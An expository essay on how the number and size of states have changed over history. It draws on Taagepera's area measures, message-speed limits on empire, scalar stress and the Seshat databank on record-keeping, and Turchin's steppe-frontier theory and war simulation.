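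Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816--2011*, argued that the Correlates of War criteria excluded entire systems of states, and identified 363 states that had existed at some point since 1816. Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2*, lowered the population threshold from 100,000 to 10,000, and the total rose to 482. They kept the requirements that a state govern its own population and that its sovereignty be either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant international actors.

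That total covers two centuries, and a state that lost its independence and regained it can appear more than once. Gianyar, a kingdom on Bali, has three entries. A review of their 2025 book, *Before Colonization*, in the Asian Review of Books reports about 219 states in 1820 alone, more than nine times the Correlates of War figure.

The two lists therefore give different histories of the nineteenth century. In the Correlates of War list, the number of states grew, partly because non-European states were included only once they met European diplomatic standards. In Butcher and Griffiths's list, the number fell as colonial empires expanded, until the two counts converged around the First World War. Nearly half of the 120 entries they added in 2020 ended between 1881 and 1911, including the Benin Empire in West Africa, which Britain conquered in 1897. Seventeen of the added entries were small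 German and Italian states, such as Frankfurt and Lucca, most of which disappeared during national unification.

The figure of 219 is only approximate. Butcher and Griffiths (2025), in *Before Colonization*, found that fuzzy borders and overlapping sovereignty were more common outside Europe. In many of these states, a ruler's authority weakened with distance from the capital until it overlapped with a neighbour's. Whether a half-independent lord on the edge of a kingdom counts as a separate state is a matter of judgement. Starting in 1820 also affects the count, because India had many states then, partly as a result of the Mughal Empire's breakup during the previous century.

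The list's threshold of 10,000 people excludes the independent bands and villages that still existed in 1820 in Amazonia, New Guinea, Australia and much of Africa. By the broader definition of a polity, the number in 1820 must have been at least in the thousands, far more than today. Most of these communities have since come under a state's rule, though a few kept their practical independence for a long time. Carneiro considered the Kuikuru completely autonomous in 1953, although every atlas showed their land as part of Brazil.

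### The increase since 1945

The United Nations had 51 founding members in 1945 and has 193 today. The largest increase came from the end of the European colonial empires, which had become costly to hold.

| Year | UN members | Main additions since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 51 | founding members |
| 1955 | 76 | newly independent Asian states, and older states such as Italy and Spain |
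| 1975 | 144 | former colonies, mostly African, with 16 African states joining in 1960 alone |
| 1990 | 159 | remaining colonies, mostly in the Caribbean, the Pacific and southern Africa |
| 1993 | 184 | 12 former Soviet republics, 4 former Yugoslav republics, and others |
| 2011 | 193 | small Pacific states, Switzerland, East Timor, Montenegro and South Sudan |

UN membership somewhat exaggerates the increase in the number of states, because Italy, Spain and Switzerland were already independent in 1945 but joined later. However, Ukraine and Byelorussia were founding members although both were part of the Soviet Union. The UN total also excludes some later cases, such as Kosovo, which the Correlates of War Project has counted as a state since 2008.

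The effective number is much less sensitive to new states, because nearly all of them are small. The six largest states in Taagepera's data for the 1990s are Russia, Canada, China, the United States, Brazil and Australia. Together they hold about 62 of the world's 133 Mm² of dry land, and the squares of their areas add up to about 705. Suppose that equal-sized states divide the remaining 71 Mm²:

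| Total number of states | Area of each smaller state | Sum of all squares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1.57 Mm² | 816 | 21.7 |
| 193 | 0.38 Mm² | 732 | 24.2 |

The number of states nearly quadruples, but the effective number rises by only about a ninth. Even if the smaller states broke up into villages, the effective number could not exceed about 25 as long as the six largest stayed intact.

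The effective number actually rose more than this, from 9 in 1925 to 24 in 1995, because the largest polities also shrank. In 1925 the British Empire contributed about two-thirds of the sum of squares, so its end, including the separation of Canada and Australia, mattered far more than the number of new states it created. The Soviet break-up had a similar but smaller effect. The square of the territory ruled from Moscow fell from 497 to 292, enough to account for nearly all of the increase from 19 to 24.

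### Has the trend reversed?

Since the First World War, the number of states has clearly risen. Whether that reverses the long trend towards fewer and larger polities depends on the measure. Taagepera fitted an exponential curve to five thousand years of effective numbers by area:

N = 1300 e^(−0.0019t)

Here t is the year CE, and N halves about every 365 years. The curve gives 33 or 34 for 1925 and about 29 for 1995, but the actual numbers were 9 and 24 respectively. By area, the world of 1925 was far more concentrated than the trend predicts, and by 1995 the break-up of empires had brought it most of the way back.

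The case for a reversal is stronger when polities are measured by population. Taagepera's population curve gives about 6 effective polities for 1995, but the actual number was 15. Part of the difference is due to faster population growth outside China, which would have made the world's population less concentrated even if no borders had changed.

Neither comparison is conclusive. Individual values for area lie up to ten times above or below the fitted curve, so the world could become much more fragmented and still be within the range of past variation. Taagepera did not expect this to happen soon. He calculated that the effective number by area would stay below 30 even if Russia lost its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet became independent, and Kashmir and the Sikh region left India. The world would return to the fragmentation of 1500 only if the largest states broke up even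 where they have no clear linguistic divisions, including in the United States, Australia, Brazil and the Han Chinese parts of China.

Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, are more cautious about the near future. They point out that the number and size of states have often changed thoroughly within a hundred years. The increase since 1945 has lasted about eighty years, which is too short to tell a lasting reversal from another temporary departure from the trend.

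## Message speed, transport and delegated rule

Whether states are likely to grow again depends partly on why they grew before. Taagepera attributes that growth mainly to the speed of communication. A king loses a province if he hears of a revolt too late, or if his orders and troops take too long to arrive. Faster messages should therefore let him hold much more land, because area grows with the square of distance.

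### From speed to area

Suppose that a ruler loses control of any place more than T days from his capital, and that messages travel v kilometres a day. He can then govern up to a distance of vT. If his capital lies at the centre of open country, the largest territory he can hold is a circle with that radius:

A = π(vT)²

Doubling the speed of messages quadruples the area. To double the area, speed has to rise by only 41 percent.

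Taagepera put the maximum area before about 700 BCE at 1.3 Mm² and converted it to a circle with a radius of about 650 km. He assumed that a messenger on horseback, without fresh horses along the way, covered at most 100 km a day, so news from the border would have taken about a week to reach the capital. He concluded that control faded beyond that distance. The 5 Mm² he allowed for the Persian empire corresponds to a radius of about 1,300 km.

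Taagepera derived the week from the areas it is meant to explain, so it is not independent evidence for the theory. In *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*, Marchetti and Ausubel used mostly Taagepera's areas for twenty empires and arrived at a limit of 14 days' travel from the capital. At 100 km a day, that would allow an area of 6.2 Mm², nearly five times what any state had reached before 700 BCE. They explain the 14 days by a need for subordinates to renew their submission to a chief once every lunar month, which they trace to women's fertility cycles. They call this a "daring anthropological leap", and nothing in the sizes of empires supports it over simpler explanations.

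Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *Empire Shapes, Languages, and Reigns*, found that continental empires tend to be almost one and a half times as wide from east to west as from north to south, because they spread along a climate zone. An ellipse of that shape with an area of 5 Mm² would stretch about 1,550 km east and west of its centre and about 1,030 km north and south.

### Relays and revocable governors

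The Persians built post stations about every fourteen miles along the Royal Road, which ran from Susa in south-western Iran to Sardis near the Aegean. Couriers could keep up a fast pace by changing to fresh horses at each station. According to Marchetti and Ausubel, they covered the 1,600 miles in a week, or about 370 km a day.

This was much more than the theory requires. Persia was about four times as large as any earlier empire, so messages needed to travel only twice as fast. At 370 km a day, a one-week limit on message travel allows an empire of 21 Mm², almost four times Persia's actual size. Marchetti and Ausubel also give a speed of 500 km a day, which would allow 38 Mm².

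The Persian king's army was far slower than his couriers. Scheidel (2013), in *The shape of the Roman world*, uses a marching speed of 30 km a day for Roman armies but says this may be too high for long expeditions. The king could hear of a revolt in Sardis within a week, but if his army marched at that speed, troops from Susa would take almost three months to get there.

A distant governor therefore needed enough soldiers and money to deal with trouble on his own, and he could use both to rebel. Taagepera argued that earlier rulers could not delegate power and reliably take it back, so governors they did not supervise closely tended to become independent princes. He suggested that Persia's system of satrapies, or provinces under appointed governors, may have been the "secret weapon" behind its growth.

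*Early Rider Empires (−600 to +600)* (2024), another chapter of *More People, Fewer States*, also credits Persia with splitting power within each province. The Greek writer Xenophon described garrison commanders who answered to the king, not the satrap, so a satrap who wanted to rebel had to win them over first. Royal inspectors, known as the "eyes and ears of the king", toured the provinces and reported back.

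A few centuries later, as Taagepera describes, China divided authority in each province among three officials who watched one another. Under the Qin dynasty these were a civil governor, a military commander and an inspector. China also rotated officials frequently to keep them from building a local following.

The case for delegation rests mostly on this logic and on descriptions of offices. Nobody has measured how well ancient rulers controlled their governors, and Taagepera inferred largely from Persia's growth that it must have improved its organisation. Bureaucracy was not new. Taagepera acknowledged that, by the sociologist Shmuel Eisenstadt's criteria, ancient Egypt was a bureaucratic empire but Persia only a prebureaucratic one. Later empires became very large while delegating in different ways. The Qin and Han dynasties ran China through a harsh, centralised bureaucracy, while Rome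 left much of its government to local communities.

### Runner, rider and engineer empires

*From Populations to Empires and the Role of Technology*, a chapter of *More People, Fewer States*, attributes the growth of empires through the runner, rider and engineer ages to skill in delegation as well as message speed. The table compares the area of the largest empire in each age with the area the formula allows if control fades after a week.

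| Age | Dates | Fastest messages | Major empires | Area within a week | Largest empire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner | 3000 to 600 BCE | up to 100 km a day | 20 | 1.5 Mm² | Assyria, 1.4 Mm² |
| Rider | 600 BCE to 1800 CE | about 370 km a day | 66 | 21 Mm² | Mongol Empire, 24 Mm² |
| Engineer | since 1800 | almost instantaneous | 12 | all dry land | British Empire, 35.5 Mm² |

The formula fits the first two ages surprisingly well, but partly by luck. The speeds are rough estimates, and squaring them magnifies any error. The Mongol Empire had also split into largely independent khanates by the time it reached 24 Mm².

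Message speed does not explain when empires grew within an age. Persia already had horse relays around 500 BCE, but the record for the largest empire took another 1,800 years to rise from 5.5 to 24 Mm². Taagepera saw no qualitative difference between the technology and organisation of Genghis Khan's empire and those of Persia. Something other than faster messages must therefore account for most of the growth between the two empires.

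The labels also overstate the importance of the horse. The Inca had no horses, but relays of runners carried messages over their 40,000 km of roads, and Marchetti and Ausubel write that a message from the farthest frontier reached the capital, Cuzco, in 14 days. Taagepera lists the Inca empire at 2 Mm² in 1500 CE, larger than any empire of the runner age. The chain of stations was what mattered, and it took a good deal of organisation to build and supply.

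The boundary at 1800 is questionable too. By then Russia already covered 17 Mm² and Spain 13.5 Mm², although neither had a telegraph or steamships. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *The Last Rider Empires (1200 to 1800)*, describe these centuries as a shift from horses to sails, but trace the first transoceanic empires to a "curiosity revolution" in western Europe that encouraged exploration. In 1978 Taagepera had dated the third phase from around 1600 and attributed it to European technology, which he argued was advancing so quickly that Europeans could conquer other peoples before those peoples could adopt it. He noted that long-distance messages did not become appreciably faster until the telegraph.

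The British and Russian empires far exceeded the one-week limit. Seshat's *Fastest Individual Communication* records the shortest travel time from a state's capital to its most remote provincial capital. This journey took 113 days in the British Empire between 1690 and 1849, and 30 to 40 days in Russia between 1776 and 1853. Yet by 1850 the British Empire was the largest in the world, covering 23 million square kilometres.

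Britain and Spain governed such distant lands through viceroys and governors who could decide most matters without waiting for instructions. Marchetti and Ausubel call this a weak and dangerous solution, but Spain held most of its mainland American empire for about three centuries. The formula is therefore best understood as a limit on direct rule from the capital. A ruler can hold more land by delegating more power, but risks losing the land to the delegates.

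### The cost of moving goods and armies

Moving armies needed food, and carrying food overland was very expensive before railways. ORBIS, the Stanford model that Scheidel helped create, estimates the time and cost of travel in the Roman world around 200 CE. It links about 750 places by 85,000 km of roads, 28,000 km of rivers and canals, and 900 sea routes. Its freight costs are based on the maximum prices that the emperor Diocletian set in 301.

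Scheidel compares these costs with figures from other societies. Each row below sets the cheapest form of transport at 1.

| Place and date | Sea | Downriver | Upriver | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire, 301 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 52 |
| England, early 1700s | 1 | 5 | 5 | 23 |
| China, 1202 | no figure | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The English source gives a single figure for rivers in both directions. At the Roman rates, shipping grain 2,000 km by sea cost about as much as carting it 38 km. Diocletian's figures were legal maximums, and the prices people actually paid may have been different. However, Scheidel argues that sea transport would still be far cheaper than road transport even if the gap were half as large. He also thinks that Roman sea transport was unusually cheap because one state controlled the whole Mediterranean and had reduced piracy and tolls. If so, the empire's size helped to lower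 the cost of holding it together.

Rome's borders roughly match these travel costs. Taagepera and Nemčok found that the borders largely follow a rule, reaching up to 400 km inland and 2,200 km from Rome. A circle with a radius of 2,200 km would cover about 15 Mm², but Rome held only 4.4 Mm² of land around a sea of 2.5 Mm². Deserts and hostile neighbours account for some of the difference. Still, Scheidel's simulations indicate that Rome expanded in line with the cost of travel, and that the same costs shaped the empire's later division.

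Travel in the Roman Empire was slow, even though shipping was cheap. Live Science's *New Interactive Map Calculates Travel Times in Ancient Rome* reports that the fastest July journey from Rome to London takes 27 days in a model of Roman travel. Rome still governed southern Britain for more than three and a half centuries, mostly through governors who commanded their own legions.

Railways greatly reduced the disadvantage of land transport. In the United States of the 1890s, rail freight cost well under a tenth as much per kilometre as freight by wagon. Marchetti and Ausubel write that Russia built the Trans-Siberian Railway so that messengers could reach Vladivostok in 14 days, which is about 660 km a day from Moscow. An army marching 30 km a day would need around ten months. But a telegraph line had reached Vladivostok in 1871, twenty years before work on the railway began, so the railway's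 main military value was in moving troops and supplies. Even with the railway, Russia lost its war with Japan in 1904–05.

### The telegraph as a test

No point on Earth is more than about 20,000 km from any capital. A message travelling day and night at 120 km an hour can cover that distance in a week, and a telegraph signal is far faster. By 1872 telegraph lines connected London to India and Australia. If message speed had been the main obstacle to larger empires, the largest should have grown enormously from then on.

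*Engineer Empires (From 1800 Onward)* links the expansion of the largest states to steamships and the telegraph. The British Empire grew from 23 Mm² in 1850 to a record 35.5 Mm² in 1920, but about two-thirds of that area was already British before there was a telegraph to India. No state has come close to the British record since the 1920s, although messages and transport have become much faster.

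In the age of steamships, a ruler could send orders instantly but might still wait weeks for his troops, which is one defence of the theory. Aircraft have since removed most of that delay. Taagepera observed in 1978 that even small powers could strike anywhere in the world in fewer days than a pharaoh needed to get a message to his border guards, citing Israel's raid in Uganda and Cuba's intervention in Angola. Marchetti and Ausubel argue that aircraft make a global empire possible and that one might appear within a couple more generations. They may be right that such an empire is possible, but slow travel cannot explain why none has appeared yet.

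Taagepera also suggested that the telegraph, radio and aircraft raised the minimum size of the largest state, even if they did not keep raising the maximum. The timing is again a problem, because Russia already covered 9.5 Mm² in 1650, before any of these inventions. That was almost four times the earlier minimum. Fast communication did not create such large states, though it may have helped them survive.

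A more basic difficulty is that every large state gained the telegraph at about the same time. Officials in London could send orders to Delhi within hours, but officials in Paris could do the same with Saigon. In 1925 European states ruled 64 percent of the Earth's dry land, but from several rival capitals, and no state gained enough of an advantage to absorb the others.

The colonies also caught up technologically, and faster messages could not restore the European empires' advantage. Taagepera thought that these empires had depended less on superior organisation than on the technological weakness of the peoples they conquered, and that this advantage disappeared as technology spread.

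The formula can explain why no Bronze Age king ruled 5 Mm² directly, because much of his territory would have been too far away to govern. It cannot predict how close a state will come to the limit or how long it will stay there. The limit has been larger than the Earth since the telegraph.

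## Writing, records and the handling of information

A fast message helps a ruler only if someone in the capital has time to read it, decide what to do and keep track of the decision. That work grows faster than the population, because people deal with one another as well as with the ruler.

### Scalar stress

Gregory Johnson, in *Organizational Structure and Scalar Stress*, a 1982 paper in archaeology, traced the problem to the number of pairs in a group. If each of n members deals with each of the others, the number of pairs is

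n(n − 1)/2

A group of 4 has 6 pairs of members, a group of 6 has 15, and a group of 10 has 45. Johnson used the term "scalar stress" for the strain this increase puts on decision-making.

Johnson drew on experiments in which groups of two to about twenty people solved problems together. Decisions improved as groups grew to about six members, and up to that size groups without a leader sometimes did better than groups with one. Leaders emerged most often in groups of six. In leaderless groups of more than six, members agreed less and were less satisfied with the results. He suspected that each person can follow only so many exchanges at once, but admitted that it was hard to say why the limit should be six.

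The !Kung, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa who decide by consensus, offered a test outside the laboratory. Camps of 40 to 60 people had three or four serious disputes a year, while a camp of 100 to 150 people had one about every two weeks. The larger camp had roughly 7.5 times as many disputes, with only 2.5 times as many people but about 6.3 times as many pairs of people. Johnson counted pairs of extended families instead and got a ratio of 7.4, which is closer still. The number of pairs clearly predicts disputes better than the number of people does, but with only three camps and such rough dispute rates, it is impossible to tell whether pairs of people or pairs of families matter.

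### Groups of groups

A camp of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs, far too many for everyone to settle matters with everyone else. Its roughly nine extended families form only 36 pairs. Johnson suggested that the !Kung might agree first within families and then between them, although he conceded that he did not know how this worked. He found a similar pattern in highland New Guinea, where political units ranged from 180 to 2,400 people but contained only about four clans on average.

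This arrangement lets a group grow without a chief, but decisions take longer because a new proposal may have to go back to every family. Eventually the group has to split or put some members permanently in charge. In *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression*, Alberti (2014) used splits among the Hutterites, a communal Christian sect in North America, to estimate the community size at which stress becomes critical.

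A permanent hierarchy can grow much larger. Johnson gave its potential population as

population = S × C^L

where S is the size of the basic community, C is the span of control, or the number of units under each superior, and L is the number of levels of control. Turchin and Gavrilets (2009), in *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, found an average span of 8 in six historical empires. With villages of 300 people, five levels could therefore cover 300 × 8⁵, or about 10 million people. Eight levels could cover 5 billion and nine could cover 40 billion, so a government of everyone alive today would need only four more levels than a government of 10 million.

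Reports and orders become distorted as they pass from level to level. If, for illustration, each level passed on 90 percent of what it received, 59 percent would survive five levels and 39 percent would survive nine. Because these losses accumulate, a large hierarchy needs records that officials can check without relying on one another's memory. Johnson asked whether writing had developed partly for this reason, but left the question open.

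Some prehistoric settlements are hard to reconcile with his theory. *The Standard Model, the Maximalists and the Minimalists* discusses the Trypillia mega-sites, huge Neolithic settlements in what is now Ukraine. If people occupied 500 houses at once, scalar stress implies four levels of decision-making, but archaeologists have found no material trace of such a hierarchy. A much smaller population may explain this, but anyone who uses the theory to lower the population estimate cannot also count the sites as evidence for it.

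### The Seshat databank

To test whether larger societies need better records, researchers need comparable information on many societies. The Seshat databank exists to provide it. Research assistants code the features of past polities, and historians and archaeologists guide and check their work.

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, sampled 30 regions. They chose three in each of ten parts of the world, one where centralised societies appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between. They coded the polities that held each region at every century mark, from as early as 9600 BCE in some places to around 1800 or 1900 CE. This produced 414 records covering 285 polities.

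Nine characteristics combine 51 variables. Three measure size: the polity's population, its territory and the population of its largest city. The other six are hierarchical levels, government, infrastructure, writing and record-keeping, the kinds of texts people wrote, and money.

Turchin and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of measures that explains the most variation among cases. The first component explained 77.2 percent of the variation, compared with the roughly 11 percent that each component would explain if the nine characteristics were unrelated. All nine characteristics rose together, although the researchers had expected two main components, one for scale and one for everything else. They concluded that a single measure of social complexity could describe very different societies.

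This shows that large polities usually have writing and money, but not which came first. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with points along a sine wave. The first principal component runs along the length of the wave and explains 98 percent of the variation, but it doesn't capture the wave's rise and fall.

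### The scale and information thresholds

Shin and colleagues looked for such a wave in the Seshat data, using the second component, which explains only 6 percent of the variation. Writing, money and texts raise a polity's score on this component, while territory and population lower it. A polity with a high score therefore has better records than others of similar overall complexity. Along the first component, the average score fell, rose and fell again.

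The first turning point is called the Scale Threshold. Polities below it mainly gain people and land, while in those above it, writing, texts and money improve faster than size. This shift happened in nearly all the Old World regions, so a few unusual cases cannot have produced the pattern. Upper Egypt was near the threshold around 3600 BCE, and Iceland and the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico were near it around 1000 CE.

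The second turning point is the Information Threshold, beyond which size again grows faster. Susiana, in south-western Iran, was near it around 3000 BCE, and Upper Egypt around 2100 BCE. Shin and colleagues suggest that poor records had held back growth and that better ones allowed it to resume. However, the curve shows only relative growth, so polities between the thresholds did not necessarily stop growing.

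The evidence for the second threshold is weaker. A state that already has the most advanced writing and money on Seshat's list cannot score any higher on them, but its population and territory can keep increasing. Shin and colleagues acknowledged that this ceiling might explain why polities become more alike in the final stage. This ceiling might also make growth in size appear to resume.

Shin and colleagues illustrate the sequence with the Kansai region of Japan, which crossed the Information Threshold between 400 and 500 CE. By 600 it had a palace, a national treasury, and a script and fiscal policies modeled on China's. The dominant clan greatly expanded its territory in the fifth and sixth centuries. They presume that the administrative advances helped, but the two developments overlap too much to establish this from the dates.

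*Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (Bae, Shimao and colleagues, 2026), a newer analysis, supports the general direction. It models the histories of 25 Seshat regions between 3800 BCE and 1800 CE. In the model, each change combines an average tendency with random variation, and both depend on a society's current size and capacity to process information. Small societies with little of that capacity tend to grow and to get better at processing information. Random variation is high among small societies and lower among large ones that process information well.

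Bae and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times from the position of Latium, the region around Rome, in 700 BCE. The average run followed the region's actual long-term direction, but individual runs varied widely. Societies in the model therefore tended to become larger and better organised, but much depended on chance. The model describes how societies tend to change but does not identify the cause. The study is also not fully independent support, since Hajime Shimao and David Wolpert also worked on the 2020 one.

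Polities may need little extra organisation to grow. In the preprint *Social complexity promotes cooperation and functional integration in large-scale societies*, Sandeford, Turchin and colleagues (2026) predict that territory rises with population to the power of 5/6, and complexity with population to the power of 1/6. They report that data on hundreds of polities support both figures. A polity with ten times as many people would then have 6.8 times as much land but be only 1.5 times as complex. If the rule held far beyond the range of the data, a state of 8 billion people would need to be only about a third more complex than India.

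### Inca khipu and steppe confederations

The Inca ran their empire without a script. Their officials kept accounts on khipu, cords that recorded numbers through the type and position of their knots. Of the six American regions that Shin and colleagues studied, only Cuzco under the Inca crossed the Information Threshold. But its score on the second component was exceptionally low, because the empire was very large for its scores on writing and money.

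If khipu served the same purposes as written accounts, the Inca case supports the idea that large states need records, but Seshat's measures undervalue the records the Inca had. If Seshat's scores are right, the Inca crossed the threshold without the improvements in handling information that supposedly make it possible. In either case, a state could grow large without script or coins.

Shin and colleagues argue that most American societies stayed too small to need writing, probably because they lacked animals that could carry people or heavy loads. Their sample omits the Aztecs, Teotihuacan and the Maya. Omitting the Maya matters because Shin and colleagues report finding no small societies with sophisticated information processing, yet the Maya had a full writing system and lived in many rival kingdoms. Most Greek city-states were also small, but they had coins and a rich literature.

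Turchin and Gavrilets write that some steppe confederations had up to five levels of hierarchy and millions of people, but no bureaucracy, cities or literate elite until they conquered farming states. The Xiongnu confederation was one of the largest. A ruler who dealt with a few chiefs and left them to manage their own followers had little use for tax registers. Turchin and Gavrilets add that these confederations depended on neighbouring farming empires to stay united.

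The Mongols needed records once they ruled farmers. Genghis Khan adopted the Uyghur script before most of his conquests, and he and his successors employed literate officials from China and Persia to collect taxes. Records therefore seem to matter more for closely governing a large settled population than for claiming a large territory.

### Missing data and borrowed writing

Evidence for much of Seshat is scarce, especially for early societies. Turchin and colleagues accept that coding this evidence involves many subjective judgements. They argue that because the reasons and references for Seshat's entries are published, critics can challenge an entry and test whether a different one changes the result.

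About 3,700 of the 21,000 values in the 2018 study were missing. Leaving out every incomplete record would have discarded nearly half the data and kept only one record from Australia and Oceania. Turchin and colleagues instead filled the gaps with plausible values, repeated this many times, and analysed each version. This method keeps poorly documented societies in the sample, but it assumes that their characteristics are correlated in the same way as those of well-documented societies, which is part of what the study was meant to test.

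Treating missing data as evidence of absence can cause serious errors. In 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and other Seshat researchers reported in *Nature* that belief in moralising gods appeared only after societies had become complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the team had recorded unknown cases as absences and that the conclusion depended on this choice. Early societies without writing left little evidence of their beliefs, so the method could date belief in such gods too late. The team retracted the paper in 2021 but defended its conclusion in a later reanalysis. A similar error could affect the dating of writing, because early texts on palm leaves, cloth or bark may have decayed.

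Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the groups they find in the Seshat data. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, sorted 271 Seshat societies into two types with five subgroups. Shin and colleagues found two clusters as well, but concluded that the less complex one was probably an artefact of how developed each region already was when its Seshat record began.

Neighbouring polities are not independent cases either. Japan took its script from China, and small states often adopt a larger neighbour's writing or money. To test whether their results held across regions, Turchin and colleagues left out one region at a time and predicted its polities' characteristics from the rest. On their measure, 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The median score was 0.91 for North America, 0.53 for Europe and 0.08 for Southeast Asia. The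 North American result is the most persuasive, because societies there developed almost entirely without contact with Eurasia. Still, only a few peoples invented writing independently, so hundreds of records provide only a handful of independent tests of its effects.

The many studies that use the Seshat databank do not independently confirm one another, because they share a data source. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, counts eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use Seshat.

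### Did records enable growth or follow it?

Italy is the best example in the 2018 study of record-keeping that came before a large state. Its polities had writing, texts and coins before Rome's great expansion, and kept them after the empire fell. Turchin and colleagues argue that keeping these tools makes it easier for a polity to recover its former size. But Italy's literate polities stayed small for centuries before Rome expanded, so writing cannot explain why the expansion happened when it did.

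In Shin and colleagues' sequence, causation can run in both directions, since growth creates a need for records and records then permit more growth. A third factor could drive both growth and record-keeping. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* contrasts explanations based on population and information with those that emphasise outside pressures such as environmental risk, and later Seshat research gives a large role to military technology. Shin and colleagues suggest that some societies may have collapsed because their records did not keep up with their size, but they consider the databank too small to test this.

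Kohler, Bird and Wolpert claim in *Social Scale and Collective Computation* that crossing the Information Threshold allows "more or less unlimited growth in scale". Yet Upper Egypt was near the threshold around 2100 BCE, and no state exceeded about 1.4 million km² for the next fifteen centuries. Writing may have removed one limit on the size of states, but other limits remained.

Later improvements in records could still support the theory. Coins appeared in western Anatolia shortly before 600 BCE, and the Persians did much of their administration in Aramaic, which had 22 letters compared with cuneiform's hundreds of signs. These changes fit the date of the Persian jump much better than the invention of writing does. But Persia also introduced horse relays and a new system of governors at about the same time, and data taken once a century are too sparse to separate the effects of these changes.

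## Steppe frontiers and cavalry warfare

Cavalry and iron weapons also reached western Asia in the centuries before Persia's rise. Peter Turchin, who also worked on the Seshat studies, argues that war, above all with mounted nomads, made premodern empires so large.

*A theory for formation of large empires* (Turchin, 2009) describes a feedback loop between steppe nomads and neighboring farmers. Nomads on horseback raid villages and small states. Farmers who unite can raise bigger armies, so larger states are more likely to survive. A few raiders can extract little from a large state, so the nomad tribes have to join forces too. Their confederation then threatens farmers on a larger scale. Turchin calls the resulting pairs of farming states and nomad confederations "mirror empires".

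Nomads had little reason to build large states on their own. Their herds were hard to store, and the nomads themselves were hard to tax because they could fight and could move their wealth. Their rulers therefore had to take goods from farmers by robbing them, extorting tribute from their states, or controlling trade routes. Turchin took this argument from the anthropologists Thomas Barfield and Nikolay Kradin. Barfield called the steppe confederations "shadow empires" because they formed in response to a large farming empire and lived off its wealth. He argued that larger farming empires had larger confederations beside them.

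The Xiongnu faced the Qin and Han dynasties, the Turks faced the Sui and Tang, and the Mongols faced the Song. Barfield's account explains why a united China had a large confederation on its border. Turchin adds that the nomads helped unite China. The dates of the first pair fit Barfield's account better, since the Qin finished conquering their rivals in 221 BCE, about twelve years before the Xiongnu united. The Mongols fit neither account well. Genghis Khan united them in 1206, when China was divided, and his successors conquered all of China instead of living off its tribute.

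### Where the largest empires began

Turchin listed the states that covered at least one million square kilometres at their peak between 3000 BCE and 1800 CE, leaving out Europe's overseas empires. Turchin and Gavrilets counted 65 of them. More than 90 percent arose in or next to the dry belt that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi. The exceptions were the Roman, Carolingian, Khmer and Inca empires, and perhaps Lithuania-Poland, which expanded into the steppe in the fourteenth century.

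The pattern also holds within regions. Turchin counted fifteen unifications of China, some partial, and only the Ming unification began in the south. Nearly all the capitals were also in the north, even after the economic centre had moved to the Yangtze valley by about 1000 CE. In South Asia, Turchin and Gavrilets counted nine unifications, also mostly partial. Five came from the northwest, where the dry belt enters the subcontinent; three came from the north and one from the west.

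The 90 percent figure is less impressive than it looks. An early version of Turchin's paper placed these origins at "steppe frontiers", but the dry belt also includes deserts such as Arabia, where the Caliphate began. As Manning points out in *Book and Sword*, the list, like Ciliberti's, counts Chinese dynasties separately but Rome and Byzantium as one.

Measuring empires by area also favours dry regions, because thinly settled grassland is easier to claim than farmland. Japan had nearly 30 million people in the eighteenth century, but too little land to make the list. Most of the list comes from Taagepera, so it shares the uncertainties in his area estimates.

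### A simulation of war and cooperation

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulation that avoids some of these problems. The simulation divides Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 km on each side. Each square with farming begins as an independent polity. The squares that border the steppe begin with military technologies, which represent innovations such as chariots, mounted archery and stirrups. These technologies spread from square to square and never disappear.

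Communities can also have "ultrasocial" traits, costly norms and institutions that help very large groups cooperate. Examples are professional bureaucracy and trust in people outside one's own ethnic group. A community is much more likely to lose such a trait than to gain one, so without war these traits would be rare. War favours them because they make a polity more powerful:

power = 1 + βUS

Here U is the average number of ultrasocial traits per community, S is the number of squares in the polity, and β sets how much the traits matter. Defenders get a bonus for high ground. If the attacker's power is A and the defender's is D, the chance of a successful attack is

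(A − D) / (A + D)

An attacker three times as powerful as the defender therefore wins half the time, while a weaker attacker always fails.

The winner annexes the square and may replace its traits with the winner's own. Replacement is more likely when the attacker has more military technologies, and less likely in mountains. Cavalry in the model therefore makes victory more likely to destroy the loser's institutions, without making victory itself more likely. This lets the traits of successful polities spread faster than communities lose them. The assumption has some support, since Turchin found in a survey of conquered cities that genocide was about ten times as frequent in steppe-frontier wars as in wars between culturally similar groups.

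Polities can also break up. The risk rises with size and falls with the number of ultrasocial traits, so only polities with many such traits tend to stay large.

To test the model, Turchin and colleagues mapped every state larger than about 100,000 square kilometres at 100-year intervals from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. For each of 2,647 farming squares, they counted how often it belonged to such a state in each of three 1,000-year periods. They compared these counts with the simulation's and switched off parts of the model to see which mattered.

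| Version of the model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Full model | 65% |
| Mountains have no effect | 48% |
| Military technologies start in random places | 17% |
| Military technologies have no effect | 16% |

The full model roughly reproduces the historical spread of large states. They appear first in Mesopotamia, Egypt and northern China, then spread to the Mediterranean, northern India and southern China, and last to places such as Japan, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

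The model fits much worse when the technologies start elsewhere, which is good evidence that something spreading from the edge of the steppe mattered. A separate statistical analysis supports this. In it, distance from the steppe was the best predictor of large states, ahead of how long a place had had farming and how high it was. However, the 65 percent fit comes from favourable parameter values. A broad range of values gave about 50 percent or better. Neighbouring squares often belonged to the same empire, so the 7,941 data points amount to far fewer independent tests.

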